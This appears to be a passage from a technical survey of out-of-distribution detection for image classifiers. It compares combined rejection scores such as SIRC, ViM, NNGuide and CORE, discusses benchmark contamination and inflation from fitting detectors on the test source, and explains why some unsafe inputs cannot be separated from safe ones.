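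1. Calculate the mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of $v$ on ID images.
2. Set $a = m - 3\sigma$ and $b = 1/\sigma$.
3. For each new image, calculate
$$s_{\text{SIRC}}(x) = u(x)\left(1 + e^{-b\,(v(x) - a)}\right)$$

For an image with an average $v$, the factor in brackets is 1.05, so the softmax score barely changes. The factor is 2 when $v$ is three standard deviations below the mean and 8.4 when it is five below. An image with a top probability of 95% and a $v$ five standard deviations below the mean scores $0.05 \times 8.4 = 0.42$, the same as an image with a top probability of 60% and an average $v$.

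Xia and Bouganis trained five ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-200 and tested them on nine OOD datasets. The table shows how well each score separated correct predictions from ID errors and from OOD images.

| Score | ID errors: AUROC | ID errors: FPR@95 | OOD: AUROC | OOD: FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.904 | 52.1% | 0.910 | 43.3% |
| Entropy | 0.901 | 54.1% | 0.918 | 38.2% |
| Energy | 0.821 | 69.8% | 0.921 | 35.3% |
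| SIRC, MSP and residual | 0.904 | 52.1% | 0.926 | 35.0% |
| SIRC, entropy and residual | 0.901 | 54.0% | 0.934 | 30.1% |

SIRC improved OOD detection with almost no loss in error detection, while energy improved OOD detection less and made error detection much worse. The residual had an average AUROC of only 0.585 for OOD images when used alone, so a weak score can still be useful when combined with another if it adds different information. MSP remained the best choice when ordinary errors made up most of the risk.

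Because SIRC multiplies the two parts, it can also miss strange images that the classifier labels with high confidence. If the softmax probability is 99.99%, a factor of 8.4 raises the score only from 0.0001 to 0.00084, so the monitor will probably accept the image however strange its features are. The best rule adds the two parts and would reject such an image if $g$ were high enough.

When Franc and colleagues used estimates of $r$ and $g$ in both formulas, addition usually did better. On SSB-Hard, for example, the risk was 6.4 for addition and 14.3 for SIRC. When they used existing OOD scores in place of $g$, SIRC sometimes did better. The proof that favours addition applies to the true $r$ and $g$, and existing scores may be on a different scale.

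### ViM

*ViM* (virtual-logit matching), by Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), combines energy with the residual. The residual measures unusual features that the logits may not reflect, and ViM converts this measurement into a logit for an extra "unknown" class.

1. Shift the features so that the last layer needs no constants.
2. Find the $D$ directions in which the training features vary most from this new origin. *In or Out?* (2023), the paper that introduced NINCO, sets $D$ to 1,000 for networks with at least 2,048 features.

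3. For a new image, calculate the length $\rho(x)$ of the part of its features outside those directions. This is the residual.
4. Multiply it by a constant $\kappa$, the average top logit on training images divided by their average residual. The result is the extra logit.
5. Apply softmax to all the logits. The rejection score is the probability of the extra class.

Suppose the average top logit is 10 and the average residual is 2, so $\kappa = 5$. Two images have the same logits, (10, 2, 1), but their residuals are 1.8 and 2.6. Their extra logits are 9 and 13, and their ViM scores are 0.27 and 0.95. Any score based only on the logits would be the same for both images.

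ViM ranks images in the same order as

$$\kappa\,\rho(x) - \log\sum_k e^{z_k}$$

which is the scaled residual plus the energy score. It has the additive form of the best rule, but energy is a poor stand-in for $r$. On a large convolutional network trained on ImageNet, Wang and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 0.909 for OOD images, compared with 0.866 for the best earlier method. In Xia and Bouganis's tests, however, ViM's AUROC for ID errors was only 0.806.

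A misleading residual also worsens ViM's results more than SIRC's. Xia and Bouganis found that on frames from colonoscopy videos, where the residual did worse than chance, ViM's FPR@95 was 44.6%, against 14.2% for energy alone. Adding the residual to entropy through SIRC raised FPR@95 only from 17.6% to 18.1%. On textures, where the residual was informative, ViM did best, with 7.6% against SIRC's 15.7%.

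### NNGuide

*Nearest Neighbor Guidance for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and Teoh, 2023) introduces *NNGuide*, which multiplies the classifier's confidence by a measure of similarity to training images. $E(x)$ denotes the log-sum-exp of the logits, which is high for images the classifier is confident about.

1. Store the features and the value of $E$ for a random 1% of the training images.
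2. For a new image, calculate the cosine similarity between its features and each stored vector, and multiply it by the stored image's $E$.
3. Average the ten largest products to get $G(x)$.
4. Use $-E(x)\,G(x)$ as the rejection score.

The second step gives more weight to neighbours with high classifier confidence, which reduces the influence of odd training images. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, average FPR@95 was 27.8% for NNGuide, 40.0% for energy and 42.7% for KNN. Adding the energy and KNN scores gave 34.0%, and NNGuide without the weighting by stored confidence gave 36.2%. On a smaller network trained on CIFAR-100, AUROC was 0.864 for NNGuide and 0.855 for energy. Park and colleagues attribute this small gain to weak features and a weak classifier, since the method depends on both.

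*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes how multiplication can fail. Suppose all the stored images have $E = 10$. A familiar image with $E = 10$ and a similarity of 0.9 gets a product of $10 \times 10 \times 0.9 = 90$. An OOD image with the same $E$ but a similarity of 0.5 gets 50, so it looks less safe. But if the OOD image has unusually large features that raise its $E$ to 20, its product becomes $20 \times 10 \times 0.5 = 100$, and it looks safer than the familiar image.

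### CORE

*CORE*, the 2026 method from earlier sections, removes the predicted class's direction from the features and uses the direction of what remains. Let $\phi$ be the features and $w$ the weight vector of the predicted class.

1. Split the features into a part along $w$ and an orthogonal residual:
$$\phi_{\perp} = \phi - \frac{\phi^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$
2. For each class, average the residuals of its training images and scale the result to unit length.
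3. For a new image, calculate the cosine similarity between its residual and the average for the predicted class.
4. Standardize this similarity and $E(x)$ by subtracting their training means and dividing by their standard deviations.
5. Add the two numbers and reverse the sign to get the rejection score.

Suppose a class has $w = (1, 0, 0)$ and its average residual points along (0, 1, 0). Images with features (4, 3, 0) and (4, 0, 3) get the same logit for this class, but the similarities of their residuals to the average are 1 and 0. ViM uses only the length of its residual, whereas CORE measures how well the residual's direction matches the predicted class.

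The table gives average AUROC for detecting OOD images, using eight OOD datasets for each network.

| Network and known data | Energy | Residual direction | CORE | ViM | NNGuide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.803 | 0.753 | 0.821 | 0.803 | 0.815 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.772 | 0.763 | 0.808 | 0.785 | 0.790 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.820 | 0.843 | 0.867 | 0.824 | 0.859 |
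| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.793 | 0.823 | 0.843 | 0.774 | 0.800 |
| Swin-B, ImageNet | 0.840 | 0.882 | 0.907 | 0.896 | 0.888 |

CORE beat both of its parts on every network, and its average of 0.849 was the highest of the 17 scores tested. Mahalanobis++ came second with 0.836. About 13 training images per class are enough to estimate the average residuals that CORE needs for ImageNet.

Yang and colleagues argue that CORE's two scores fail independently because they come from orthogonal components of the features. Orthogonality does not guarantee independent failure, because the residual still affects the logits of the other classes and therefore the energy score. The measured correlations between the scores, 0.30 and 0.40 in two tests, are better evidence for the claim. These tests covered only OOD detection, so they do not show how well CORE catches ordinary errors.

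### When both parts miss the same inputs

Suppose two monitors each miss 20% of unsafe inputs, and the system rejects an input if either monitor does. Only 4% of unsafe inputs get past both if their misses are independent, but 20% still do if they miss the same inputs. The combination can also reject more safe inputs than either monitor alone, up to 10% if each rejects 5%.

NNGuide's two scores overlap more than CORE's. On the ResNet-18, Yang and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.75 between its energy and neighbour scores, so the neighbour score often duplicated information already in the energy score. A low correlation doesn't help if one of the scores is uninformative. In the same test, the two scores that ComboOOD adds together, Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour, had a correlation of −0.06, but only because the Mahalanobis score was no better than chance and contributed noise.

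ComboOOD also shows that two related scores can fail together. It had the highest AUROC on the ResNet-18, at 0.877, but on the ViT-B/16 it scored only 0.712 with 1% of the training images and 0.837 with all of them. Using all the images also raised the AUROC of nearest-neighbour distance (KNN) alone from 0.448 to 0.778. Much of KNN's poor result on this network, reported earlier, therefore came from storing too few images.

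Near-OOD images are difficult for CORE because related classes can have similar residuals. Its AUROC was 0.774 with CIFAR-100 as the known data and CIFAR-10 as OOD, lower than the 0.792 for energy alone. A second score may also add little for detecting ordinary errors, as Shin and Kim found when they combined distance with MSP.

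## Benchmark results and what distorts them

Most published comparisons of rejection scores come from OOD benchmarks, where "unsafe" means that an image belongs to a new class. A benchmark fixes the known images and the OOD images so that research groups can compare their scores. The choice of images can change a result as much as the choice of score.

### How a standard test works

OpenOOD v1.5, the source of several tables in earlier sections, is the usual reference. Zhang and colleagues built it after surveying more than 100 papers and finding no consistent choice of test images. It has four versions, with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet or a 200-class subset of ImageNet as the known data. The ImageNet version uses these images:

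| Role | Images |
|---|---|
| ID test set | 45,000 ImageNet validation images |
| Near-OOD sets | SSB-hard (49,000 images from 980 other classes) and NINCO (5,879 images) |
| Far-OOD sets | iNaturalist (plants), Textures, and OpenImage-O (general photographs) |
| For tuning only | 5,000 other ImageNet validation images and 1,763 other OpenImage-O images |

A researcher computes the rejection score for the ID test set and each OOD set, calculates an AUROC for each ID-OOD pair, and averages the near-OOD and far-OOD results separately.

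In the CIFAR versions of the benchmark, the near-OOD sets show objects, as CIFAR does, while the far-OOD sets show digits, textures and scenes. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too varied for such a division, so for ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues called an OOD set "near" if the scores available in 2023 did badly on it.

The separate tuning images are there to prevent tuning on the test source, which made ODIN's original results hard to interpret.

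### Results by family

These are AUROC values from 2023, with near-OOD before the slash and far-OOD after it. LogitNorm trains the network on logit vectors scaled to a fixed length, which discourages overconfidence.

| Family | Score or method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | MSP | 0.880 / 0.907 | 0.803 / 0.778 | 0.760 / 0.852 |
| Outputs, edited features | ASH | 0.753 / 0.785 | 0.782 / 0.806 | 0.782 / 0.957 |
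| Distance | Relative Mahalanobis | 0.898 / 0.922 | 0.802 / 0.829 | 0.770 / 0.864 |
| Distance | KNN | 0.906 / 0.930 | 0.802 / 0.824 | 0.711 / 0.902 |
| Combination | ViM | 0.887 / 0.935 | 0.750 / 0.817 | 0.721 / 0.927 |
| Changed training | LogitNorm | 0.923 / 0.967 | 0.785 / 0.815 | 0.746 / 0.915 |
| Training with outliers | Outlier exposure | 0.948 / 0.960 | 0.883 / 0.814 | – |

No family of methods does best on every benchmark. Changing the training helps most on CIFAR-10, but ASH on an ordinary network has the best ImageNet result in the table. ASH on a network trained with AugMix, which mixes altered copies of each training image, achieved the highest near-OOD result on ImageNet, 0.822. Zhang and colleagues left out generative models because nobody had shown that these models work at the scale of ImageNet.

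Later papers add methods to this comparison, but not always under equal conditions. *RankOOD* (Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to put all the classes in a fixed order for each predicted class, since OOD images tend to break that order. Its near-OOD AUROC, averaged over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, was 0.854, compared with 0.839 for MSP and 0.893 for outlier exposure. The paper's figures for the older methods match those of 2023 exactly, including the spread between runs. The standard networks behind those figures trained for 100 passes through the data, while RankOOD trained for 300 or 500, so part of its small lead over MSP may come from the extra training.

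The 2023 ImageNet figures above also come from a single network, a ResNet-50. In October 2026, Lee and Kang published averages over 11 ImageNet networks, including several transformers, and six CIFAR-100 networks. VarRatio is their own score, described below. An asterisk marks scores whose settings they chose using the test images, which gives those scores an unfair advantage.

| Score | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
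|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.772 | 0.852 | 0.781 | 0.750 |
| Energy | 0.718 | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.770 |
| GEN* | 0.799 | 0.901 | 0.789 | 0.772 |
| ReAct* | 0.757 | 0.865 | 0.778 | 0.787 |
| KNN* | 0.761 | 0.897 | 0.780 | 0.801 |
| ViM* | 0.769 | 0.912 | 0.754 | 0.813 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.799 | 0.923 | 0.754 | 0.812 |
| VarRatio | 0.820 | 0.938 | 0.765 | 0.828 |

Energy clearly beat MSP on far-OOD images with the ResNet-50 but did worse than MSP on average over the 11 networks. Energy's overall AUROC ranged from 0.525 to 0.904, depending on the network. Distance scores do best on ImageNet, but scores computed from the logits still do better on near-OOD images for CIFAR-100.

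Lee and Kang also repeated part of the 2023 test on the same ResNet-50. Four of six scores almost exactly matched their 2023 results on near-OOD images, but three of those four were about 0.007 lower on far-OOD images, probably because the image sets differed slightly. Differences of that size between two papers therefore mean little.

### Known objects in OOD sets

An OOD set is *contaminated* if some of its images show known classes. For example, a photograph labeled "kitchen" in a collection of scenes may also show a microwave, which is an ImageNet class. If a monitor accepts the photograph because it recognizes the microwave, the benchmark counts this correct decision as an error.

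Suppose a share $q$ of an OOD set shows known classes, and the monitor treats these images like any other known images. If $F$ is the FPR@95 on the real OOD images, the measured value is

$$0.95\,q + (1-q)\,F$$

With $q = 20\%$ and $F = 10\%$, the benchmark reports 27%. Even a perfect score could not get below 19%.

*In or Out?* measured this problem by drawing 400 images from each of 11 popular OOD sets and removing every image that contained an ImageNet object. Rozumnyi and colleagues later compared the full sets with these cleaned samples, using EVA02-L, a large transformer. For each entry, they report the lowest FPR@95 among 21 scores.

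| OOD set | Images left of 400 | FPR@95, full set | FPR@95, cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species | 172 | 40.2% | 15.1% |
| SSB-hard | 208 | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| SSB-easy | 151 | 30.0% | 7.3% |
| Places | 153 | 25.3% | 9.2% |
| Textures | 288 | 21.2% | 9.7% |
| iNaturalist | 383 | 1.2% | 0.5% |

The average over all 11 sets fell from 22.6% to 12.2%. Contamination also affects OpenOOD, where nearly half of the sampled SSB-hard images contained a known object.

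The formula overestimates FPR@95 for some sets. For Places, it predicts about 62%, but the measured value is 25.3%. Evidently, a known object in the background does not always make the network score a picture as if it belonged to a known class.

The same team created NINCO as a clean replacement. According to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), it has 5,879 images from 64 classes, and the team inspected each one by hand. Many scores worked better than earlier tests had suggested. But many combinations of score and network failed very simple checks, so the team warned against assuming that a score will work with any classifier.

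### New classes or a new look

Even with clean labels, OOD images from a different source may also differ in lighting, framing or image quality, and a score can do well by detecting these differences, known as covariate shift. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) was designed to reduce them. Its 31,807 images come from 637 classes in ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The 637 classes were chosen by hand to avoid any that overlapped with the known ones or looked too similar. On this set, many modern scores lost their advantage because they had responded more to covariate shift than to new classes.

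OpenOOD's *full-spectrum* test adds corrupted images, artistic renditions and newly collected photographs of known classes to the ID test set. With these additions, near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet fell by more than 0.10 for most methods, and MSP's fell from 0.760 to 0.608. A score that detects only new classes should have done as well as before.

Zhang and colleagues regard this as a serious weakness, because a person would still call a blurred dog a dog. However, the ResNet-50 classified only 54% of the enlarged ID set correctly, so it mislabeled nearly half of the images that the test counts as safe. A monitor built to catch errors should reject the mislabeled images.

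### New classes inside ImageNet

Rozumnyi and colleagues found OOD images that come from the same source as the in-distribution ones. Their benchmark, Fi-ImageNet-1k (September 2026), consists of mislabelled images from the ImageNet validation set. For example, one photograph labelled "electric ray" shows a Denison barb, a fish that is not among the 1,000 classes.

The images come from the review of unassigned validation images described earlier. Two annotators judged each image independently. If they disagreed, a third joined them, and the image received a verdict only if all three agreed. The benchmark's 655 images show 522 unknown classes. In 358 of the images, the object is closely related to the original label, such as another breed or a related species.

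Even the label "no ImageNet class" was unreliable. The relabelling project had given this label to 474 of the images it left unassigned, but the annotators found a known class in 197 of them.

Rozumnyi and colleagues tested the 21 scores on eight supervised networks. The table shows FPR@95 for about half of the scores on four of the networks. DINOv3 has 6.7 billion weights and learned from unlabelled images, and only its last layer was trained on ImageNet.

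| Score | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | EVA02-L | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.8% | 78.3% | 70.5% | 80.2% |
| Energy | 88.9% | 74.5% | 67.2% | 70.8% |
| ASH | 86.4% | 95.7% | 87.2% | 94.2% |
| DICE | 88.4% | 97.3% | 84.7% | 88.1% |
| KNN | 91.5% | 83.5% | 75.3% | 84.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 91.0% | 69.2% | 66.7% | 93.0% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 82.3% | 69.0% | 65.0% | 74.8% |
| Relative Mahalanobis++ | 80.2% | 70.5% | 65.0% | 64.4% |
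| ViM | 87.0% | 73.9% | 68.2% | 79.8% |
| NNGuide | 88.9% | 79.4% | 72.4% | 75.4% |

In the best result for any supervised network, the monitor still accepted 64.4% of the new-class images. On every network, a score from the Mahalanobis family was either the best or within 2.3 percentage points of the best. Scores that edit the features or weights did worst as a group. A random score would accept 95% of the images, and ASH was within about a percentage point of that on five of the eight networks.

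The benchmark has only 655 images, so each percentage has a margin of error of up to 3.9 points, which is too large to tell which of the leading rejection scores is best. On EVA02-L, the lowest FPR@95 was 65.0% on this benchmark, compared with 16.9% on NINCO and 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD, a gap far too large for the margin of error to explain.

These images are unusually hard by design. The people who checked ImageNet's original labels had mistaken each one for a known class. ImageNet's training images probably contain similar mistakes, so the networks probably learned from some barbs labelled as rays. The 64.4% is therefore a result for the most deceptive new classes and is weak evidence about performance on a typical unfamiliar picture.

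Vision-language models did no better when they compared the images only with the known class names. The best FPR@95 for each of eight models ranged from 71.8% to 87.0%. Adding names of close relatives of each known class lowered the FPR@95 of SigLIP2, the best of these models, to 51.3%. Also adding general WordNet names lowered it to 51.2%, the lowest value for any combination of model and score that did not use the true names of the OOD objects.

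The best list of names depends on the images. For iNaturalist's plants, average FPR@95 was 1.2% with the WordNet names and 40.4% with the close relatives. Across 13 other OOD sets, the average was 46.8% with both lists together, barely better than the 47.2% with WordNet alone.

Rozumnyi and colleagues also removed the 655 images from the ID test set, along with 980 others that the annotators could not resolve. This has much less effect than cleaning the OOD set. Suppose the 655 had stayed among the 50,000 ID images and the monitor accepted 65% of them. A threshold that accepted 95% of the whole set would then accept 95.4% of the other images, so the FPR@95 would hardly change. However, about 230 of the 2,500 refusals counted as false alarms would be correct.

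### Learning the dataset instead of novelty

Some detectors use OOD images to choose a constant, to weight several scores or to train a small network. Researchers usually fit such a detector on some images from an OOD set and test it on others from the same set. This checks that the detector hasn't just memorized individual images, but the detector may still have learned to recognize the dataset.

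Lee and Kang measured how much this matters. They split the ID images and every OOD set into halves, then compared two procedures:

1. *Same set.* Fit the detector on half of the ID images and half of one OOD set. Test it on the other halves.
2. *Held out.* Fit the detector on the same ID images and on halves of all the *other* OOD sets. Test it on the same images as before.

They call the difference in AUROC *inflation*. The linear fits in the table use a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights chosen to separate ID from OOD images.

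| What the fit uses | ImageNet, same set | ImageNet, held out | CIFAR-100, same set | CIFAR-100, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 0.8913 | 0.8913 | 0.8084 | 0.8084 |
| One constant | 0.8991 | 0.8939 | 0.8228 | 0.8075 |
| 13 summary scores, linear | 0.9209 | 0.9015 | 0.8523 | 0.8042 |
| All features, linear | 0.9891 | 0.9165 | 0.9451 | 0.7470 |
| All features, small network | 0.9908 | 0.9141 | 0.9421 | 0.7454 |

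The linear fit on all features looks nearly perfect on ImageNet, but it loses most of its advantage over VarRatio on an unfamiliar OOD set. On CIFAR-100, it ends up worse than VarRatio, which requires no fitting. Its FPR@95 changes even more, rising from 5.0% to 35.3% on ImageNet and from 26.2% to 79.8% on CIFAR-100.

Researchers commonly choose a single constant on the OOD set that OpenOOD designates for tuning, then use it for every test. Lee and Kang found that this practice causes practically no inflation, with AUROC values of 0.8940 and 0.8941 on ImageNet and 0.8074 and 0.8073 on CIFAR-100. The designated set is also one of the test sets in each benchmark, so the constant is not completely independent of the test, but tuning a single constant apparently allows little overfitting to one dataset.

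### VarRatio, the untuned reference

To judge what fitting adds, Lee and Kang needed a strong score with nothing to tune. MahaVar needs a constant $\alpha$ to weight the variance of the class distances against the nearest distance. *VarRatio* uses the ratio of the two instead:

$$s_{\text{VarRatio}} = \log \min_c d_c - \log \text{Var}_c[d_c]$$

Suppose two images have nearest squared distances of 10 and 12, and variances of 100 and 150. With $\alpha = 0.01$, their MahaVar scores are 9 and 10.5, so the second image looks more suspicious. If a different feature scale multiplies all squared distances by 10, the variances grow by a factor of 100. The MahaVar scores become 0 and −30, which reverses the order. The VarRatio scores are −2.30 and −2.53 before rescaling and −4.61 and −4.83 after it. Both fall by 2.30, so their order doesn't change.

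VarRatio had a higher average AUROC than Mahalanobis++ on 16 of the 17 networks. It still requires the training features and their labels, but no OOD images.

### Where the inflation comes from

Ordinary overfitting would get worse with more adjustable weights. Lee and Kang tested this by fitting networks of different sizes to the same 13 summary scores. Increasing the number of weights from 13 to about 540,000 raised the inflation by only 0.016 and lowered the held-out AUROC by 0.003.

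The kind of input mattered much more. One experiment used a list of an image's distances to all known classes as input, always in the same class order. Another used the same distances sorted from smallest to largest, which removes the information about which class each distance belongs to. On ImageNet, the inflation was 0.083 for the unsorted list and 0.031 for the sorted one. On CIFAR-100, it was 0.168 for the unsorted list and 0.068 for the sorted one. The unsorted list had the higher inflation on all 17 networks.

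A detector fitted on plant photographs could learn, for example, that images close to the class "daisy" are usually OOD. This rule works for other plant photographs but not for pictures of textures. Sorting the distances removes this shortcut.

A formula describes the loss for linear fits. Let $\Delta_t$ be the shift from the average ID features to the average features of OOD set $t$, measured in units that account for the features' covariance. A detector fitted on set $t$ looks along $\Delta_t$ and benefits from its full length. A detector fitted on the other sets looks along their average shift. If $\theta_t$ is the angle between the two directions, it benefits only from the part $\|\Delta_t\|\cos\theta_t$. The loss is therefore

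$$\|\Delta_t\|\,(1 - \cos\theta_t)$$

This is zero if all OOD sets differ from the known images in the same direction, and equals the full length if set $t$ differs in a direction perpendicular to those of the other sets. The formula measures separation on a scale with no upper limit, unlike AUROC. Across 274 combinations of input and network, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.973 with the measured losses.

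The held-out result depends on which other OOD sets are available. Inflation fell as Lee and Kang fitted the detector on more of them, and it was still falling when they had used every set they had. The same-set result can be the relevant one if a developer has images from the source that the classifier will encounter, such as a camera with a known fault, but only the held-out result is informative for unforeseen inputs.

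### What to check in a reported result

The first question is whether the OOD images used for fitting came from the same source as the test images. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2019) warned about this years before Lee and Kang measured it. It used three datasets at a time: one as the known data, one for fitting the detector and its threshold, and one for the test. An ordinary network trained to tell the first two apart was almost perfect on new images from them, but its accuracy fell to 68% on the third dataset, where guessing would give 50%. ODIN did best on realistic images, but its average accuracy was below 80%. Because the threshold was set using the second dataset, it may be badly placed for the third, which lowers accuracy but does not affect AUROC.

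How researchers choose and prepare the OOD images also affects benchmark results. Zhang and colleagues excluded two popular sets because resizing had left visible artifacts that made the images easy to detect. They also avoided ImageNet-O because its images were chosen to fool a ResNet-50, which makes MSP look worse than it would on images chosen without reference to any score.

The benchmarked network should be similar in both training and design to the one the developer plans to use. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, plain Mahalanobis distance was close to the best score on ViT-B/16 but close to chance on DINOv3.

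Small gains need evidence from several training runs. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 network three times, ASH's far-OOD AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.026, larger than the gap between many of the methods they compared.

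## Why some unsafe inputs cannot be separated

If an unsafe image and a safe one produce the same features and logits, no score computed from them can tell the two images apart. In this section, "unsafe" means out-of-distribution (OOD) until the discussion of deliberately altered images.

### Dogs that look like cats

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), Li, Lu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. It labelled 95% of images from these classes correctly. They used the Mahalanobis score to try to detect photographs of dogs and got an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The network's features for dogs overlapped almost completely with its features for cats. A network can tell cats from airplanes and trucks by fur or legs, which dogs also have, so training did not require it to learn how cats and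 dogs differ.

Logits are calculated from the features, so they cannot separate inputs that the features do not separate. A small network trained on cars and trucks confidently labelled dogs as trucks, and its confidence scores for dogs had almost exactly the same distribution as those for real trucks.

Li, Lu and colleagues argue that better formulas cannot solve this problem. A distance score measures how far an image's features are from the training features, and a logit score measures how unsure the classifier is about which known label to choose. Neither measures whether the image came from another source. Images from another source often do have distant features or leave the classifier unsure, which is why these scores can do well on benchmarks, but the training doesn't guarantee either.

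The overlap between two groups limits every possible score. Let $o$ be the share of probability that the feature distributions of ID and OOD images have in common, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical distributions. At any threshold, the share of OOD images refused can exceed the share of ID images refused by at most $1-o$. The ROC curve therefore misses at least a triangle with two sides of length $o$, which gives

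$$\text{AUROC} \le 1 - \frac{o^2}{2}$$

When the ID and OOD distributions overlap completely, AUROC cannot exceed 0.5. With an overlap of 0.2, AUROC can still reach 0.98, but a monitor that rejects 5% of ID images can reject at most 85% of OOD images.

Networks with a narrow task may be especially prone to this problem. If all the training images are X-rays, recognizing an X-ray does not help a network tell one disease from another. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) proves that a network which keeps only the information it needs for its labels discards everything about the type of image. The proof assumes that the type of image is independent of the features that determine the class, and that compression is perfect, which real networks do not achieve.

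Their experiments also suggest a partial remedy. A ResNet-50 fine-tuned on narrow datasets had an FPR@95 of 38.9% for images of other types. Using nearest-neighbour distance in the features of a general pretrained network lowered this to 0.9%, but accepted 79.7% of images that were of the same type but from new classes. Yang and colleagues therefore use the pretrained features to filter out other types of image and the classifier's features to check the rest. Another network can therefore contain information that the classifier lacks, though new classes within the narrow field remain difficult to detect.

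### How much information the features contain

Li, Lu and colleagues estimated the limit on ImageNet by training a linear classifier on labelled ID and OOD features from four networks, then testing it on other images from the same sources. Even with this labelled data, which no real monitor would have, the classifier could not clearly separate the ID images from difficult OOD images. The researchers call the remaining error, one minus the classifier's AUROC, irreducible for any method based on features.

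This conclusion is too broad, because the experiment shows a limit only for linear detectors. Suppose a feature is 0 for every ID image, −3 for half of the OOD images, and 3 for the other half. A linear detector using this feature has an AUROC of 0.5, but the distance from zero separates the groups perfectly. The experiment also used only the features just before the logits, and earlier layers may contain more information.

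The linear result may still be a good estimate, since a small nonlinear network did almost no better than a linear fit in Lee and Kang's same-source tests. Those tests used different OOD sets from Li, Lu and colleagues' tests, so they do not show how much a nonlinear detector could gain in the latter.

Even when the features contain the necessary information, a monitor may not pick out the relevant part of them. Li, Lu and colleagues calculated the main directions of variation in the combined ID and OOD features, then kept the 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions that gave the Mahalanobis score its highest AUROC. This raised AUROC by an average of more than 10 percentage points. On the transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap to the linear detector.

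Which directions were useful depended on the OOD images. On a ViT-S/16, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD made the score much worse at detecting textures and plants. Relative Mahalanobis and ViM, which choose or weight directions using ID data alone, did not close the gap. But Müller and Hein got some improvement without OOD data by rescaling the features.

In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) found a similar gap between supervised and unsupervised detectors. Across 19 settings and seven datasets, a linear detector trained on labelled examples had an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector fitted only to ID data matched it. The inputs to these detectors measured how a network's output changed when parts of the network were switched off.

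In the same study, a detector for scanned documents had an AUROC of 0.326 because the benchmark treated memos as OOD even though the network and the detector had both been trained on them. When Balachandran removed the memos and retrained, AUROC rose to 0.911. A result far below chance may therefore come from a faulty benchmark, which researchers should rule out before blaming the features. Balachandran's check for this fault flagged only one of 24 standard benchmark pairs, CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as OOD, probably because the classes are hard to separate.

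### Uncertainty about the wrong thing

An image of a desk may show a keyboard, a mouse and a monitor, all of which are ImageNet classes. A classifier may reasonably divide its probability among them, even though the image is an ordinary ID image. Li, Lu and colleagues used human annotations to find ImageNet images with several valid labels. Logit scores separated these from ImageNet-OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

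The opposite failure occurs when a network is confident about an image that belongs to no known class. On pictures of striped textures, every logit score tested performed about as well as chance. Across 14 networks tested on ImageNet-OOD, textures and plants, FPR@95 averaged 66.5% for MSP and more than 60% for maximum logit, entropy and energy.

Results vary widely around these averages. With maximum logit as the score, a ResNet-18 accepted 84.6% of ImageNet-OOD pictures, while ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large network pretrained on unlabelled images, accepted only 34.4% of textures. The results are strong evidence against relying on logit scores to detect new classes, but weaker evidence against using these scores to catch errors, because a classifier is more likely to be wrong when it gives two labels similar scores.

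### Do the usual remedies help?

Ensembles cannot correct a mistake that all their networks share. Five networks trained on airplanes, cats and trucks may all learn features that don't distinguish cats from dogs, in which case they will all classify a dog as a cat. Li, Lu and colleagues object more broadly to using disagreement between networks as a score, because it reflects uncertainty that the training data did not resolve. Disagreement should therefore shrink as the training data grows, even though OOD images are no less likely to appear.

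One experiment used a Bayesian last layer on fixed features from an ImageNet network. As training images were added, out-of-distribution (OOD) detection became worse and approached the result for a single set of weights. This doesn't show that disagreement among complete networks must disappear with more data, because enough data can determine all the weights of a linear layer, whereas complete networks can agree on every known image and still disagree elsewhere. Ensembles can also help when disagreement isn't measured, as Xia and Bouganis showed by averaging energy scores.

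**Outlier exposure** trains the classifier to be uncertain about a set of OOD images, but it can also make the classifier uncertain about images it should recognize. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with outliers from Tiny ImageNet. Detection improved on most new-class datasets, though not on handwritten digits. However, accuracy on known classes fell by over 10% under covariate shift, in tests that included corrupted CIFAR-10 images and photographs of the same kinds of objects from other collections. Accuracy on ordinary test images may barely change, as in Wan and colleagues' tests, so developers who use outlier exposure should also measure accuracy on shifted images.

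The performance of an added "unknown" class similarly depends on the training outliers. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the unknown class. It rejected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice. This is a severe test because two kinds of outlier offer very little variety. An unknown class worked far better in Shah's apple-leaf experiment, which used more varied outliers.

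Larger networks learn more features, but performance on ImageNet-OOD improved slowly. Even on ViT-G/14 DINOv2, the linear detector's AUROC remained more than 5 percentage points below 100%. Existing scores still fell well short of the linear detector, which was a larger problem than the detector's own limit.

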